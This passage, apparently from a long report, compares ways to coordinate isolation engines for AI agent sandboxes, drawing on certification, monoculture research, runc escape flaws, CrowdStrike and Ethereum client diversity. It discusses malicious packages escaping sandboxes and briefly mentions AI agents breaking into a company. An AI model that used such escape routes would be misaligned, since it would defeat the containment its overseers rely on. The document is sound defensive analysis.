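Critics of security certification argue that it rewards paperwork and discourages suppliers from changing a certified product, even to fix it. FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, is probably the longest-running test of this objection. These modules encrypt data and manage keys, and federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data must use validated ones. An accredited laboratory tests each module, then NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results.

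A FIPS certificate applies to specific versions, so a supplier that fixes a bug in a validated module may have to repeat part of the validation process. In December 2013, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, announced that one of the random-number generators in their validated module did not work at all. It had passed the official tests, and apparently nobody had ever used it. They planned to remove it rather than fix it because changing a validated module took so much money and effort. This bug was harmless in practice, but fixing a dangerous one would take the same money and effort.

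Certification can also miss serious flaws. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that a library in widely used security chips generated weak keys. Products containing the library had passed certification under both FIPS 140 and another major scheme.

NIST surveyed 164 modules in the programme's early years and reported that testing had uncovered security flaws in 80 of them, which suppliers could fix before agencies relied on the modules. The same survey found documentation or interpretation errors in 158 modules, so critics are right about the paperwork, but the laboratories checked more than that.

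NIST has also accepted part of the criticism, acknowledging that validation often takes too long to keep up with software development. It has been automating more of the testing, and the programme has a faster route for changes that fix published vulnerabilities. In January 2025, FedRAMP, which oversees the security of cloud services for US agencies, adopted a policy that gives suppliers more freedom to use patched versions of validated modules before a new validation is complete.

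Delays would be especially harmful for agent sandboxes, because some products pin their engine's version and already get its fixes weeks or months late. A certificate for one exact version would give suppliers another reason to keep the pin. A better baseline would cover how the supplier maintains the product. It could, for example, limit the number of days a supplier may take to adopt an engine's security fixes and require automated tests on every release.

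The Cyber Resilience Act allows this approach, because an outside body can assess a manufacturer's quality system instead of one version of its product. Under the Act's recitals, a security update that doesn't change a product's intended purpose is also not a "substantial modification", the kind of change that can require a new assessment. But a quality system is easier to describe convincingly on paper than a fixed version is, so an assessor should also look at release dates, test results and records from actual runs to check whether the supplier does what its documents describe.

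## Would a shared sandbox mean shared failures?

If a security baseline or a popular interface led most operators to use the same isolation engine, one flaw in that engine could put nearly all of them at risk at once. Security researchers call this a monoculture, after fields of identical plants that one disease can wipe out. Spreading operators across several engines limits the damage only if the engines fail for different reasons, and separately written programs share more mistakes than one might expect.

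### The argument about Windows

Seven security specialists made the best-known case against software monocultures in September 2003, when Windows dominated the personal computer market. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that this dominance was a security risk in addition to any faults in Microsoft's code. A trade association that had criticized Microsoft during its antitrust case published the report but said the seven had reached their conclusions independently.

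Geer and colleagues' main evidence was the worms Nimda and Slammer, which spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. Their report called this a cascade failure. Backup computers protect against random breakdowns but not against a cascade, because the backups have the same flaws. The report therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. It also called on Microsoft to publish its interfaces so that other companies could build replacements, because a monoculture persists when customers can't switch.

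Coding agents everywhere install packages from the same few registries, so a malicious package could reach many sandboxes within hours. If those sandboxes all used one engine, a setup script that could escape from one could probably escape from most of the others. The escape would reach each machine through the package rather than spreading by itself from one machine to the next, as a worm would. The Mac is already close to having a single engine, with eight products relying on Seatbelt.

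Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later found flaws in the argument. In Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he writes that a second system takes more money and expertise, and that one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less skilled administrators. He also thinks that two operating systems, or routers from three vendors, provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of South American potato. By that standard, the half-dozen engines under most agent sandboxes would also provide little diversity.

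### Which attacks does diversity stop?

The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop that advised the Air Force. Fred Schneider and Ken Birman of Cornell University sorted attacks by the kind of mistake each one exploits. The agent examples in the table apply their classes to sandboxes.

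| Class of attack | Whose mistake it exploits | Example for an agent sandbox | Effect of a monoculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The administrator's or user's | A policy that lets the agent upload files anywhere | Helps, if experts prepare the common configuration |
| Technology | The programmer's | A bug in the engine that allows escape | Hurts, because one attack works everywhere |
| Trust | The network designer's | A compromised agent whose credentials other systems accept | Helps somewhat, because a mixture gives the attacker more ways in |

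The last row is the least obvious. Suppose a company runs its agents under five different engines, and every agent can push code to the same repository. An attacker needs a flaw in only one engine to reach the repository, so each additional engine gives the attacker another chance.

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with its common configuration because participants believed, without data to check it, that configuration mistakes caused most successful attacks. They also expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easy mistakes were gone, so they recommended artificial diversity, in which each copy of a program arranges its memory differently. An attack that depends on the exact arrangement then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. A crash is still an outage, and the protection works only with some probability. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*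 (Birman and Schneider, 2009) similarly calls a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

Their point about configuration applies well to agents. Cardoso attributes many failures of agent sandboxes to loose policies, and a carefully written shared policy would prevent more of those failures than a wider choice of engines. Artificial diversity applies less well, because it works against attacks that depend on a program's memory layout, and some of the most serious flaws in container engines have been logic errors, which are the same whatever the layout.

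The workshop also treated every successful standard as a kind of monoculture, because every program that implements an interface inherits its mistakes. The OCI's rule about unrecognized settings could have this effect, since any conforming engine could fail to apply a protection whose name is misspelled.

### Programs that fail together

The case for diversity depends on separately written programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million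 random inputs.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. To see how often they should fail together by chance, let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which program *i* fails. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum, over all 27 programs, of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁, which predicts about 127 joint failures over a million inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

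The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. The preliminary analysis found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people get the same parts wrong.

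The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the shared mistakes. Supporters of the method, known as N-version programming, criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper says that writing several versions may help less than a calculation based on independence would predict, not that it is useless.

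Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would be expected in a million inputs, but there were 429. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent often did not help. Among the 158 pairs of programs by different agents whose failures the researchers could compare, 87 pairs had both programs fail on exactly the same inputs.

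Even so, having three programs vote on each answer reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. These averages slightly overstate the benefit of voting, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting is good at overruling one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

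Isolation engines differ from one another more than these programs did. gVisor and Firecracker use different kinds of boundary, so there is less reason to expect the same mistake in both. runc, crun and youki are more like the programs in the experiments, since all three implement the same specification in roughly the same way.

### One engine or five?

Suppose 100 operators run agent sandboxes, and each isolation engine has a 2% chance per year of a failure serious enough to hit every operator who uses it. The 2% is invented, and real flaws seldom hit every user, but the example shows the effect of using different engines.

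If 100 operators share one engine that has a 2% chance of failing each year, the expected loss is 100 × 0.02 = 2 operators a year, and the chance that all 100 fail is 2%. If the operators are split evenly among five independent engines with the same risk, the expected loss is still 2. The chance that at least one engine fails rises to 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%, but the chance that all five fail falls to 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion.

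| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Chance of some failure | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engine | 2 operators | 2% | 2% |
| Five independent engines | 2 operators | 9.6% | 3 in a billion |
| Five engines with doubled risk | 4 operators | 18.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| Five engines with a shared kernel | 2 operators | 5.9% | 1% |
| Two independent engines, nested | 0.04 operators | 0.04% | 0.04% |

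Diversity therefore doesn't reduce the average loss here, but it replaces a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent failures. An insurer that covers all 100 operators, or a government that worries about every hospital losing its systems in the same week, should much prefer five engines. A single operator has a 2% risk either way and has no selfish reason to choose an unpopular engine. If the 100 operators are teams in one company whose systems trust each other, a breach of one could spread to all, so using five engines could raise the risk of a company-wide breach from 2% to 9.6%.

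The third row assumes that five small engines each get less scrutiny than one big engine would, and that this doubles each engine's yearly risk to 4%. The chance of total failure stays tiny, but the expected loss also doubles, with two more operators likely to fail each year.

In the fourth row, half of each engine's risk comes from a kernel that all five share. A kernel flaw has a 1% chance of occurring and affects everyone, and each engine also has about a 1% risk of its own. The expected loss is still about 2, but the chance that all 100 fail rises from 3 in a billion to 1%, about half of what it would be with a single engine. Anyone who counts engines without checking what they share could underestimate the chance that all 100 fail by a factor of millions.

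The last row shows a different use of diversity. Each of the 100 operators runs one engine inside another, for example gVisor inside a microVM, so an attacker has to get through both. If the engines fail independently, each operator's yearly risk is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, and the expected loss falls to one operator every 25 years. Of the five arrangements, only this one makes the individual operator safer. But if the two engines had the same shared-kernel risk as in the fourth row, the chance of total failure would be about 1% again.

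### The runc flaws of 2019 and 2025

runc is probably the nearest thing to a monoculture among isolation engines. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes it as the default for Docker, Podman and Kubernetes. It has had two major disclosures that show what happens when such an engine fails.

In February 2019, Sarai, a runc maintainer, announced in *CVE-2019-5736* that a malicious container could take over its host under any version of runc. Sarai published a fix at the same time and gave operators a week before releasing code that demonstrated the flaw. eWeek's *Researchers Warn of Malicious Container Escape* lists 11 affected services and products at Amazon's cloud division alone.

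The consequences varied even among users of Kubernetes. According to Kubernetes (2019), customers of Google's hosted service were safe if they used its default machine image but had to act if they had chosen Ubuntu. All customers of Amazon's equivalent had to act. Older versions of Kubernetes had been validated only with Docker 17.03 or earlier, and Docker chose not to fix the open-source edition of that version. So kOps' *CVE-2019-5736*, an advisory from a project that sets up Kubernetes clusters, could offer users of those older versions only a workaround.

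In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three more flaws that allowed escape from containers, after warning suppliers privately on 16 October. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that people who ran only trusted container images were not at risk. The danger was greatest for those who let others supply the images or the files for building them. A coding agent that builds a container from an unfamiliar repository could well be in this group.

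AWS's *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) gives a schedule for one large company's fixes:

| Date in 2025 | What became available |
|---|---|
| 5 November | The public fix from runc, and updates for most of the affected AWS services |
| 6 November | Updated versions of EKS Anywhere, for customers who run Kubernetes on their own machines |
| 12 November | An updated default image for AWS Batch |
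| 17 November | Fixes for new or restarted SageMaker notebooks |
| 25 November | Fixes for the remaining SageMaker services |

So one repair covered a very large number of users, but it took up to 20 days to pass through one well-staffed company, and many customers then had to restart or update something themselves. Other routes were slower. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) announced runc fixes on 4 November, but *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), the comparison of five products described earlier, found that one standard way of installing runc on Ubuntu 24.04 never received them.

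Both episodes also confirm Knight and Leveson's warning. In 2019, the container system LXC had a similar flaw, and the developers of Apache Mesos said that theirs was vulnerable too. Systemd-nspawn was apparently unaffected because it attached to containers differently. In 2025, crun and youki had flaws similar to runc's, which Sarai describes as very easy mistakes to make. An operator who had switched from runc to crun for diversity would have gained little protection.

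A boundary other than the container helped much more. AWS reported that the 2025 flaws posed no risk of one customer attacking another, because it doesn't rely on containers to keep customers apart. Customers still had to protect the containers within their own accounts.

### CrowdStrike and the danger of fast updates

A monoculture can also fail without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, and Windows computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost services. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and it took about ten days to get nearly all of the Falcon software running again.

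Geer and colleagues' proposed limit of half would not have prevented this, because the 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Their failure caused so much disruption because they belonged disproportionately to large organizations that provide essential services. For agent sandboxes, too, the share of all users may matter less than who the users are. For example, every major bank could choose the same engine even if its share of the overall market was small.

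The outage also complicates the usual advice to install fixes quickly. CrowdStrike's update reached so many machines in 78 minutes because the company had built a system to protect customers from new threats quickly. That speed would have been a great advantage if the update had been good. Pinning the engine version in an agent sandbox would keep out a bad new release, but it also leaves old flaws in place, as it did in arrakis.

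The effect of a faulty update depends on how the product responds when its sandbox engine won't start. With METR's Hawk, a strict evaluation would not start, so everyone would notice the failure. By default, Claude Code would show a warning and continue without its local sandbox, so a bad update could leave thousands of agents working normally but unsandboxed. That would be less disruptive than an outage but possibly more dangerous.

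Nesting two engines is a good defence against escape, but it makes outages from bad updates more likely. If each engine independently has a 2% yearly chance of a bad update that stops the agent, an operator who nests them has a 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% yearly chance of such an outage.

### Does wide use make code safer?

Defenders of common software reply that popular code gets more scrutiny and faster fixes. Isolation engines provide some evidence for this. Researchers at several companies found the 2025 runc flaws, and runc's maintainers warned the developers of crun and youki before the announcement through a security group that Sarai coordinates. The Linux kernel and gVisor are continuously fuzzed in public, while the little-used libkrun has no publicly visible fuzzing.

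Many identical copies can even help protect one another. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose that independent users of the same program share the work of watching for flaws and attacks, and alert the whole group when one of them finds something. Users of a shared agent sandbox could do the same for escape attempts. This would be much less useful if each user ran a different engine, since an alert about one engine might not apply to the others.

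But wide use is a slow way to find bugs. The 2019 flaw was in every version of runc. As far as its maintainers know, so were two of the three flaws from 2025, so those two had survived for about ten years in one of the most widely used engines. The maintainers had publicly discussed one type of attack as a problem for future work, and somebody reported a working version before they had finished a thorough defence. Popularity also attracts attackers, as the Air Force workshop pointed out.

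A fix also protects only those who install it, so a monoculture can have an excellent repair team and still contain many unpatched machines. The worm Slammer spread in 2003 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Geer and colleagues say that many people delay installing patches because they don't understand their computers well enough, while operators of critical systems delay because they fear a patch will break something.

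In the worked example, with five independent engines at 2% each, the chance of losing two or more in a year, and thus at least 40 operators, is about 0.38%. A single engine would need a yearly risk of 0.38% to match that, so concentrating everyone's scrutiny on it would have to make it about five times as safe as each of the five. That is conceivable for a well-funded project compared with a neglected one, but harder to believe if large companies already maintain the five engines. If those five share a kernel, as in the fourth row, the single engine only needs to reach about 1%, or twice as safe.

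### If AI makes flaws cheap to find

All of this assumes that skilled attention is scarce, but AI is making it less scarce. Daytona closed its code in June 2026 for this reason, and a month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a UK AI Security Institute study in which an AI system completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network, and results kept improving as the researchers allowed more computing power. Stronger models have appeared since. None of this directly measures how many flaws AI can find in isolation engines, but there is no obvious reason they would be exempt.

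The main argument for a common engine weakens when AI makes flaws easy to find. If the developers of a small engine can have AI examine every release, they no longer need thousands of users and volunteers to get a thorough review, and the doubled risk in the third row of the table may mostly disappear. A little-studied engine such as libkrun could benefit most.

Capable AI also weakens the partial protection an engine gets from being uncommon. Attackers used to concentrate on popular software because each target took a lot of work. An attacker could now use AI to search all five engines in the example for vulnerabilities and write a separate attack for each. A malicious package could carry all five attacks and use whichever one matches the engine it is running in.

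AI models that help attackers find bugs could make engines fail together even when they have no code in common. Suppose a new model gives attackers a 1% chance per year of breaking every engine before the developers can respond. The engines would fail together through unrelated bugs, and the chance that all 100 operators fail would be at least 1%, as with the shared kernel. If the developers get the model first, they can use it to repair all five engines before anyone attacks. The effect therefore depends largely on who has access to the best models and how quickly products adopt the resulting fixes.

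More fixes also cause problems. A product that updates its engine every few months might cope with two serious flaws a year but not twenty. A product that installs every update immediately gives its developers less time to catch a mistake like CrowdStrike's.

AI might also make it easier to build several different isolation engines. Writing one used to be a large project, and few companies could justify writing more. Ron and colleagues got 48 working versions of their program from coding agents, which would once have required 48 programmers. An engine is far larger than that program, so the result may not apply to engines. If it does, the shared mistakes probably will too. A company that asked three coding agents to each write an engine from the same specification should expect some of the same flaws in all three, even if the agents came from rival suppliers and wrote in different languages.

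## Can there be a common standard with several implementations?

A common standard can have several implementations, as it does for containers, internet protocols and the Ethereum blockchain. Agent sandboxes could share an interface and a set of tests while running on different isolation engines. An open standard makes alternatives possible, but most people keep the engine that came with their product, so users spread across several engines only when somebody works to make that happen.

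### Which container engines do people use?

At least five isolation engines accept the Open Container Initiative (OCI)'s `config.json` file. The *OCI Runtime Spec v1.1* (2023) names runc, crun, youki, gVisor and Kata Containers. The OCI's *Implementations* list also includes a program that converts this file into a bubblewrap command. The programming blog youngju.dev (2026) reports that an image from one tool rarely fails to run on another engine.

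Nobody seems to have measured how many containers run on each isolation engine. The best usage data come from *10 insights on real-world container use* (2023), in which the monitoring company Datadog studied more than 2.4 billion containers. Among organizations with containers, 65% used Docker and 53% used containerd, and some used both. Docker and containerd are programs that start an isolation engine, and both start runc by default, so the figures suggest that runc is very common but don't measure its use. *Container runtimes in 2026* found no newer measurement. It also warns against a popular claim that containerd has a 74% share, which comes from a survey question about the projects that organizations were using or evaluating.

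Security companies have looked for runc itself. After an escape flaw in runc was disclosed in January 2024, Wiz's *Leaky Vessels* reported vulnerable copies in at least 80% of cloud environments. *'Leaky Vessels' Docker Vulnerabilities Found in Many Cloud Environments* (Nisimi, 2024) reported 60%. The two companies have different customers and may have counted at different times. Both figures leave out environments where every copy had been fixed, so runc was probably more widespread than they suggest. However, an environment counts if it has even one vulnerable copy, so neither figure shows how many containers ran under runc.

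runc therefore very probably still dominates, more than nine years after the OCI's runtime specification became stable. The alternatives are not neglected projects. The Linux Foundation's *OCI Runtimes* (2025) counts 1,976 contributors to Kata Containers, 1,238 to gVisor and 599 to crun. Developers took advantage of the open interface to build other engines, but most users had no particular reason to switch to them.

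The clearest recent move away from runc came from a change of default. Grunert (2024) reports that the community behind CRI-O, one of the programs that start engines for Kubernetes, voted to replace runc with crun because crun is faster and needs less memory. Red Hat then made crun the default in version 4.18 of OpenShift, its Kubernetes product. New clusters got crun automatically, but upgraded clusters stayed on runc, and according to Red Hat's *Document runc to crun migration for 4.18+*, the product's documentation didn't explain how to move them. Even this change added little diversity, because crun is so similar to runc that it had similar flaws in 2025.

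runc has also influenced the specification. Version 1.0 required engines to run certain hooks when a container starts, but runc ran them earlier, during creation, and other engines did the same. In 2023 the OCI changed the text to match. This was a sensible correction, but a developer who had followed the original text exactly would have built an engine that behaved differently from the others. runc doesn't fully follow the specification either. runc's *Spec conformance* lists three features that its developers have not implemented, including a rule about what happens when a hook fails.

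### The rule of two independent implementations

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a rule that makes it harder for one program to define a standard. Under its 1996 process, a specification began as a Proposed Standard, the first of three levels. To reach the second, its supporters had to document that at least two implementations with different code bases worked together. Widespread use could then qualify it for the third. If two teams can build compatible programs from the same specification, it is probably clear and probably doesn't depend on one program's quirks.

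*Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) reports that the vast majority of specifications never left the first level of the standards track. The reform merged the upper two levels into one, called Internet Standard, and dropped the requirement for a formal report. A specification still needs at least two independent implementations to reach this level, along with wide deployment and successful use. It also must not contain unused features that make it much harder to implement.

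The IETF is revising the process again. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) keeps the two-implementation rule for the top level, while a Proposed Standard usually needs no implementation. According to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, the draft was in its working group's final review in July. *Some Anachronisms in IETF Standards Process Documents* (Carpenter, 2026) repeats an old observation that the internet runs on Proposed Standards. It suggests having only one level and considering independent implementations before approval.

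A standard for agent sandboxes should probably apply the rule early too, since suppliers may never pursue a higher level once customers accept the first. Kubernetes Agent Sandbox is closest to qualifying because of cocoonstack's separate program. However, the rule mainly tests whether a standard is clear. It doesn't measure isolation or prevent 99% of users from choosing the same implementation.

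### What happened when an Ethereum client failed

Ethereum's community goes further and tries to stop any one program from getting too many users. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain without a central operator. Validators deposit its currency, ether, to take turns adding blocks of transactions and voting on one another's blocks. Each validator needs an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which handles the voting. Both kinds of client have several implementations, written by different teams to common specifications.

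A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. If a consensus client with more than a third of the deposits fails, the network can't finalize new blocks until enough validators recover. A faulty client with more than two thirds could finalize an invalid chain.

On 4 December 2025, shortly after an Ethereum network upgrade, nearly every computer running the consensus client Prysm became overloaded. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* explains that votes from out-of-date computers made Prysm repeat expensive calculations, in some cases hundreds of times at once. Over about four and a half hours, validators missed 248 of 1,344 turns to add a block and lost about 382 ether in rewards. Participation fell to 75%, but the network kept finalizing blocks because this was still above two thirds. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always,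 2025) calls the incident one of the largest disruptions since Ethereum adopted its current voting system.

Diversity limited the damage, but it also helped that the client that failed was Prysm, which had a smaller share than Lighthouse. *Client diversity*, a page on Ethereum's website, puts Prysm's share at 30.9% in October 2025 and Lighthouse's at 42.7%. If Lighthouse had failed instead, participation would have dropped to about 57% and finalization would have stopped.

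Lighthouse had also been growing. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) examined validators that use one relay, a service that passes them blocks. Those using only Lighthouse accounted for 26% of turns in early January 2025 and 39% in December, while those using only Prysm fell from 28% to 15%. Prysm's developers worried that the outage had driven more people to Lighthouse, but Data Always saw no meaningful increase in the following days. Lighthouse's share is 54.7% in Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*, which counts computers rather than deposits.

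Separately written clients have also failed together. In May 2023, Prysm and another client, Teku, were both overloaded by outdated votes. Participation fell as low as 30.7%, although Prysm had only about a third of the network. Finalization stopped for about 25 minutes on the first day and about an hour on the second. Lighthouse kept working because it dropped the outdated votes. Prysm's developers had chosen to process such votes so that their client could cope if the network split. They say Lighthouse's approach would have caused trouble in a split. Having different teams write the clients was not enough to protect the network; it also helped that their designs differed.

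Ethereum's efforts may have worked better for execution clients. In early 2024, an estimated 84% of validators used the Geth client, according to Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug*. A bug in a smaller client had just drawn attention to the consequences of a Geth failure, and 6% of the people running Ethereum's computers switched clients within a week. By October 2025, Geth's share was 41%. The estimates may use different methods, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

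Validators also have a financial reason to avoid the most popular client. If the network fails to finalize blocks for long enough, offline validators lose part of their deposits, and the penalty grows as the problem continues. A validator that fails along with many others can therefore lose much more than one that fails alone. Operators of agent sandboxes don't face a comparable penalty. An insurer could create one by charging customers more if they use the most common isolation engine, but it would need to know which engine each customer uses.

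### Leaving an engine overnight

Suppose a company runs 80 coding agents at once through Kubernetes Agent Sandbox, with runc as the isolation engine. One evening, somebody publishes a working attack on runc before a fix exists, and the company has to stop using runc by morning.

crun would be the easiest replacement, but it might well have the same flaw. gVisor is a safer choice because its boundary works differently. If the company has never installed gVisor, it could keep runc but run it without administrator rights. This might not work for the next flaw, but runc's maintainers explain in an advisory in OSV, a database of software flaws, that it completely prevented the agent from gaining extra privileges through one of the 2025 flaws.

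The table shows what would happen to each part of the setup if the company chose gVisor.

| Part of the setup | What happens in the switch | What to test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The same images start | That the compiler and package tools work |
| Commands | The agent sends the same requests | That a complete job returns a correct patch |
| Running work and snapshots | Files on separate storage survive; running programs and saved memory do not | That an interrupted job can restart from its files |
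| Network rules | Rules in the cluster's network software should still apply; rules that depend on the old engine may not | That requests to unapproved servers fail |
| Credentials | A proxy outside the sandbox can stay, but an escaped agent may already have read some keys | How quickly the company can replace every key |
| Performance | Some jobs slow down, and some hardware may not work | Speed and memory use under a full load |

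Images and commands cause the least trouble, but they also need testing. *Journey from containerization to orchestration and beyond* explains that gVisor implements only a subset of Linux's system calls, so an image can start normally and fail later when the agent runs an unusual build tool.

Slower jobs can also use up the company's spare capacity. Suppose its machines have room for 100 sandboxes and normally run 80. If each job takes 50% longer under gVisor, the same workload will need 80 × 1.5 = 120 sandboxes, and jobs will queue. The 50% is invented. The real slowdown would depend on the work, so the company would have to measure it with its own jobs.

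Even closely related engines can behave differently behind the same interface. Red Hat's *Impact OCP 4.18.22* describes an OpenShift update that included a new version of crun. The new version controlled access to devices in a way that the machines' security policy didn't allow for, so jobs on machines with Nvidia graphics processors could fail to start. One remedy was to move those machines back to runc, which customers could do quickly because the two engines share an interface.

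According to Red Hat's *Configuring the container runtime*, a change to the engine setting applies only to new workloads, and administrators have to log in to a machine to confirm which engine it will use. To complete the move, the company would therefore have to change the template, empty Agent Sandbox's warm pool, and end the jobs already running.

The best preparation is to use the second engine all the time. According to LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production*, the Ethereum operator RockLogic runs five execution clients and six consensus clients in production. A sandbox operator could send 5% of its jobs to gVisor every day, which would keep gVisor installed and updated and reveal incompatible build tools before an emergency. But staff would have to maintain two engines, and attackers would have a second one to target.

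Sometimes the quickest remedy is to fix the current implementation rather than switch to another. Prysm's developers published a workaround less than two hours after the trouble began in December 2025, and users only had to turn on a setting in the version they already had.

### Five ways to coordinate

The table compares five arrangements for agent sandboxes. The ratings are judgements based on the history of containers, Ethereum and certification, because nobody has tried all five with agent sandboxes.

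| Arrangement | Lock-in | Shared failure | Auditability | Speed of repair | Room for new designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | High | Medium, because products already share a few engines | Poor | Uneven, and customers cannot leave quickly | Very large |
| Common interface only | Lower, except for policies | High if most users keep one default engine | Poor, because identical requests can get different protection | Better for operators with a second engine ready | Large beneath the interface |
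| Interface plus security tests | Lower | Somewhat lower if operators test a second engine | Good | Better if the tests record delays | Large if the tests check results, not designs |
| One jointly maintained reference implementation | Low between suppliers, high for the program itself | Highest | Good, with one program to inspect | Quick to write a fix, but every user must install it | Small |
| Mandatory certification | Little change | Depends on how many engines pass | Good for whatever assessors check | Slow if each fix needs a new assessment | Limited by the rules |

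When suppliers don't have to coordinate, one that invents a better sandbox can release it without waiting for the others to agree. In 2016, Solomon Hykes made this argument against standardizing Docker's image format, and today it applies best to sandbox policies.

The Agentic AI Foundation is the clearest advocate of standardizing only the interface. It argues that agents shouldn't have to change when the engine or infrastructure beneath them does, and that without a common interface, every developer has to rebuild the same connection. A common interface is also the easiest arrangement to start, because suppliers don't have to agree on how much protection is enough. But the foundation promises common operations only for the parts that different systems share. And if sandboxes follow the same path as containers, most users will stay on the default engine.

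The company in the overnight example can already confirm that its agents work under gVisor. Adding security tests would also give it a standard way to confirm that they are at least as well protected as before. Nobody seems to be promoting exactly this combination for agent sandboxes, although parts of it are under way. CNCF reports that the OCI and the Open Source Security Foundation are working on standard secure configurations for container engines, which could become part of a baseline.

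Tests can miss faults, however, and every product that passes the same tests may share the faults they miss. Before the 2025 outage, Prysm's faulty code ran on Ethereum's test networks for a month without causing trouble. Before the 2023 failure, the test network had 457,000 validators while the real one had more than 560,000, and Prysm's developers concluded that the test network was not representative. A test suite for agent sandboxes would therefore need new cases from real incidents, and somebody would have to pay for adding them.

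Bruce Schneier argues for a single system because one jointly maintained program makes the most of scarce experts, and he is probably right for a small company with no security staff. *Client diversity* argues against relying on one program because a majority client puts too much strain and responsibility on a small team. Maintainers from several companies could share the work, but one mistake would still expose every user. Suppliers could instead jointly maintain a reference implementation for the interface and let operators choose the engine underneath.

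Certification is the only one of the five that can force reluctant suppliers to take part. Customers can't easily see how good a sandbox's isolation is, so a careless supplier can undercut a careful one unless both have to meet the same minimum. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will set such a minimum for many isolation engines. Its effect on fixes will depend on whether assessors examine a single version or the supplier's process for updates.

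On these five criteria, an interface with security tests looks best, because it improves both portability and auditing without requiring everyone to use one engine. It can also support certification later, since regulators could adopt tests that suppliers already use. It helps least with shared failure. A standards body could help there by applying the IETF's rule and not calling a version final until two independent implementations, preferably with different kinds of boundary, have passed the tests.

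Operators would also need to know how many others use the same engine. Ethereum's community can debate whether Lighthouse has become too popular because several groups estimate its share. Nobody publishes such figures for the engines that agent sandboxes run on, so operators and insurers can't tell when too many people depend on the same one.
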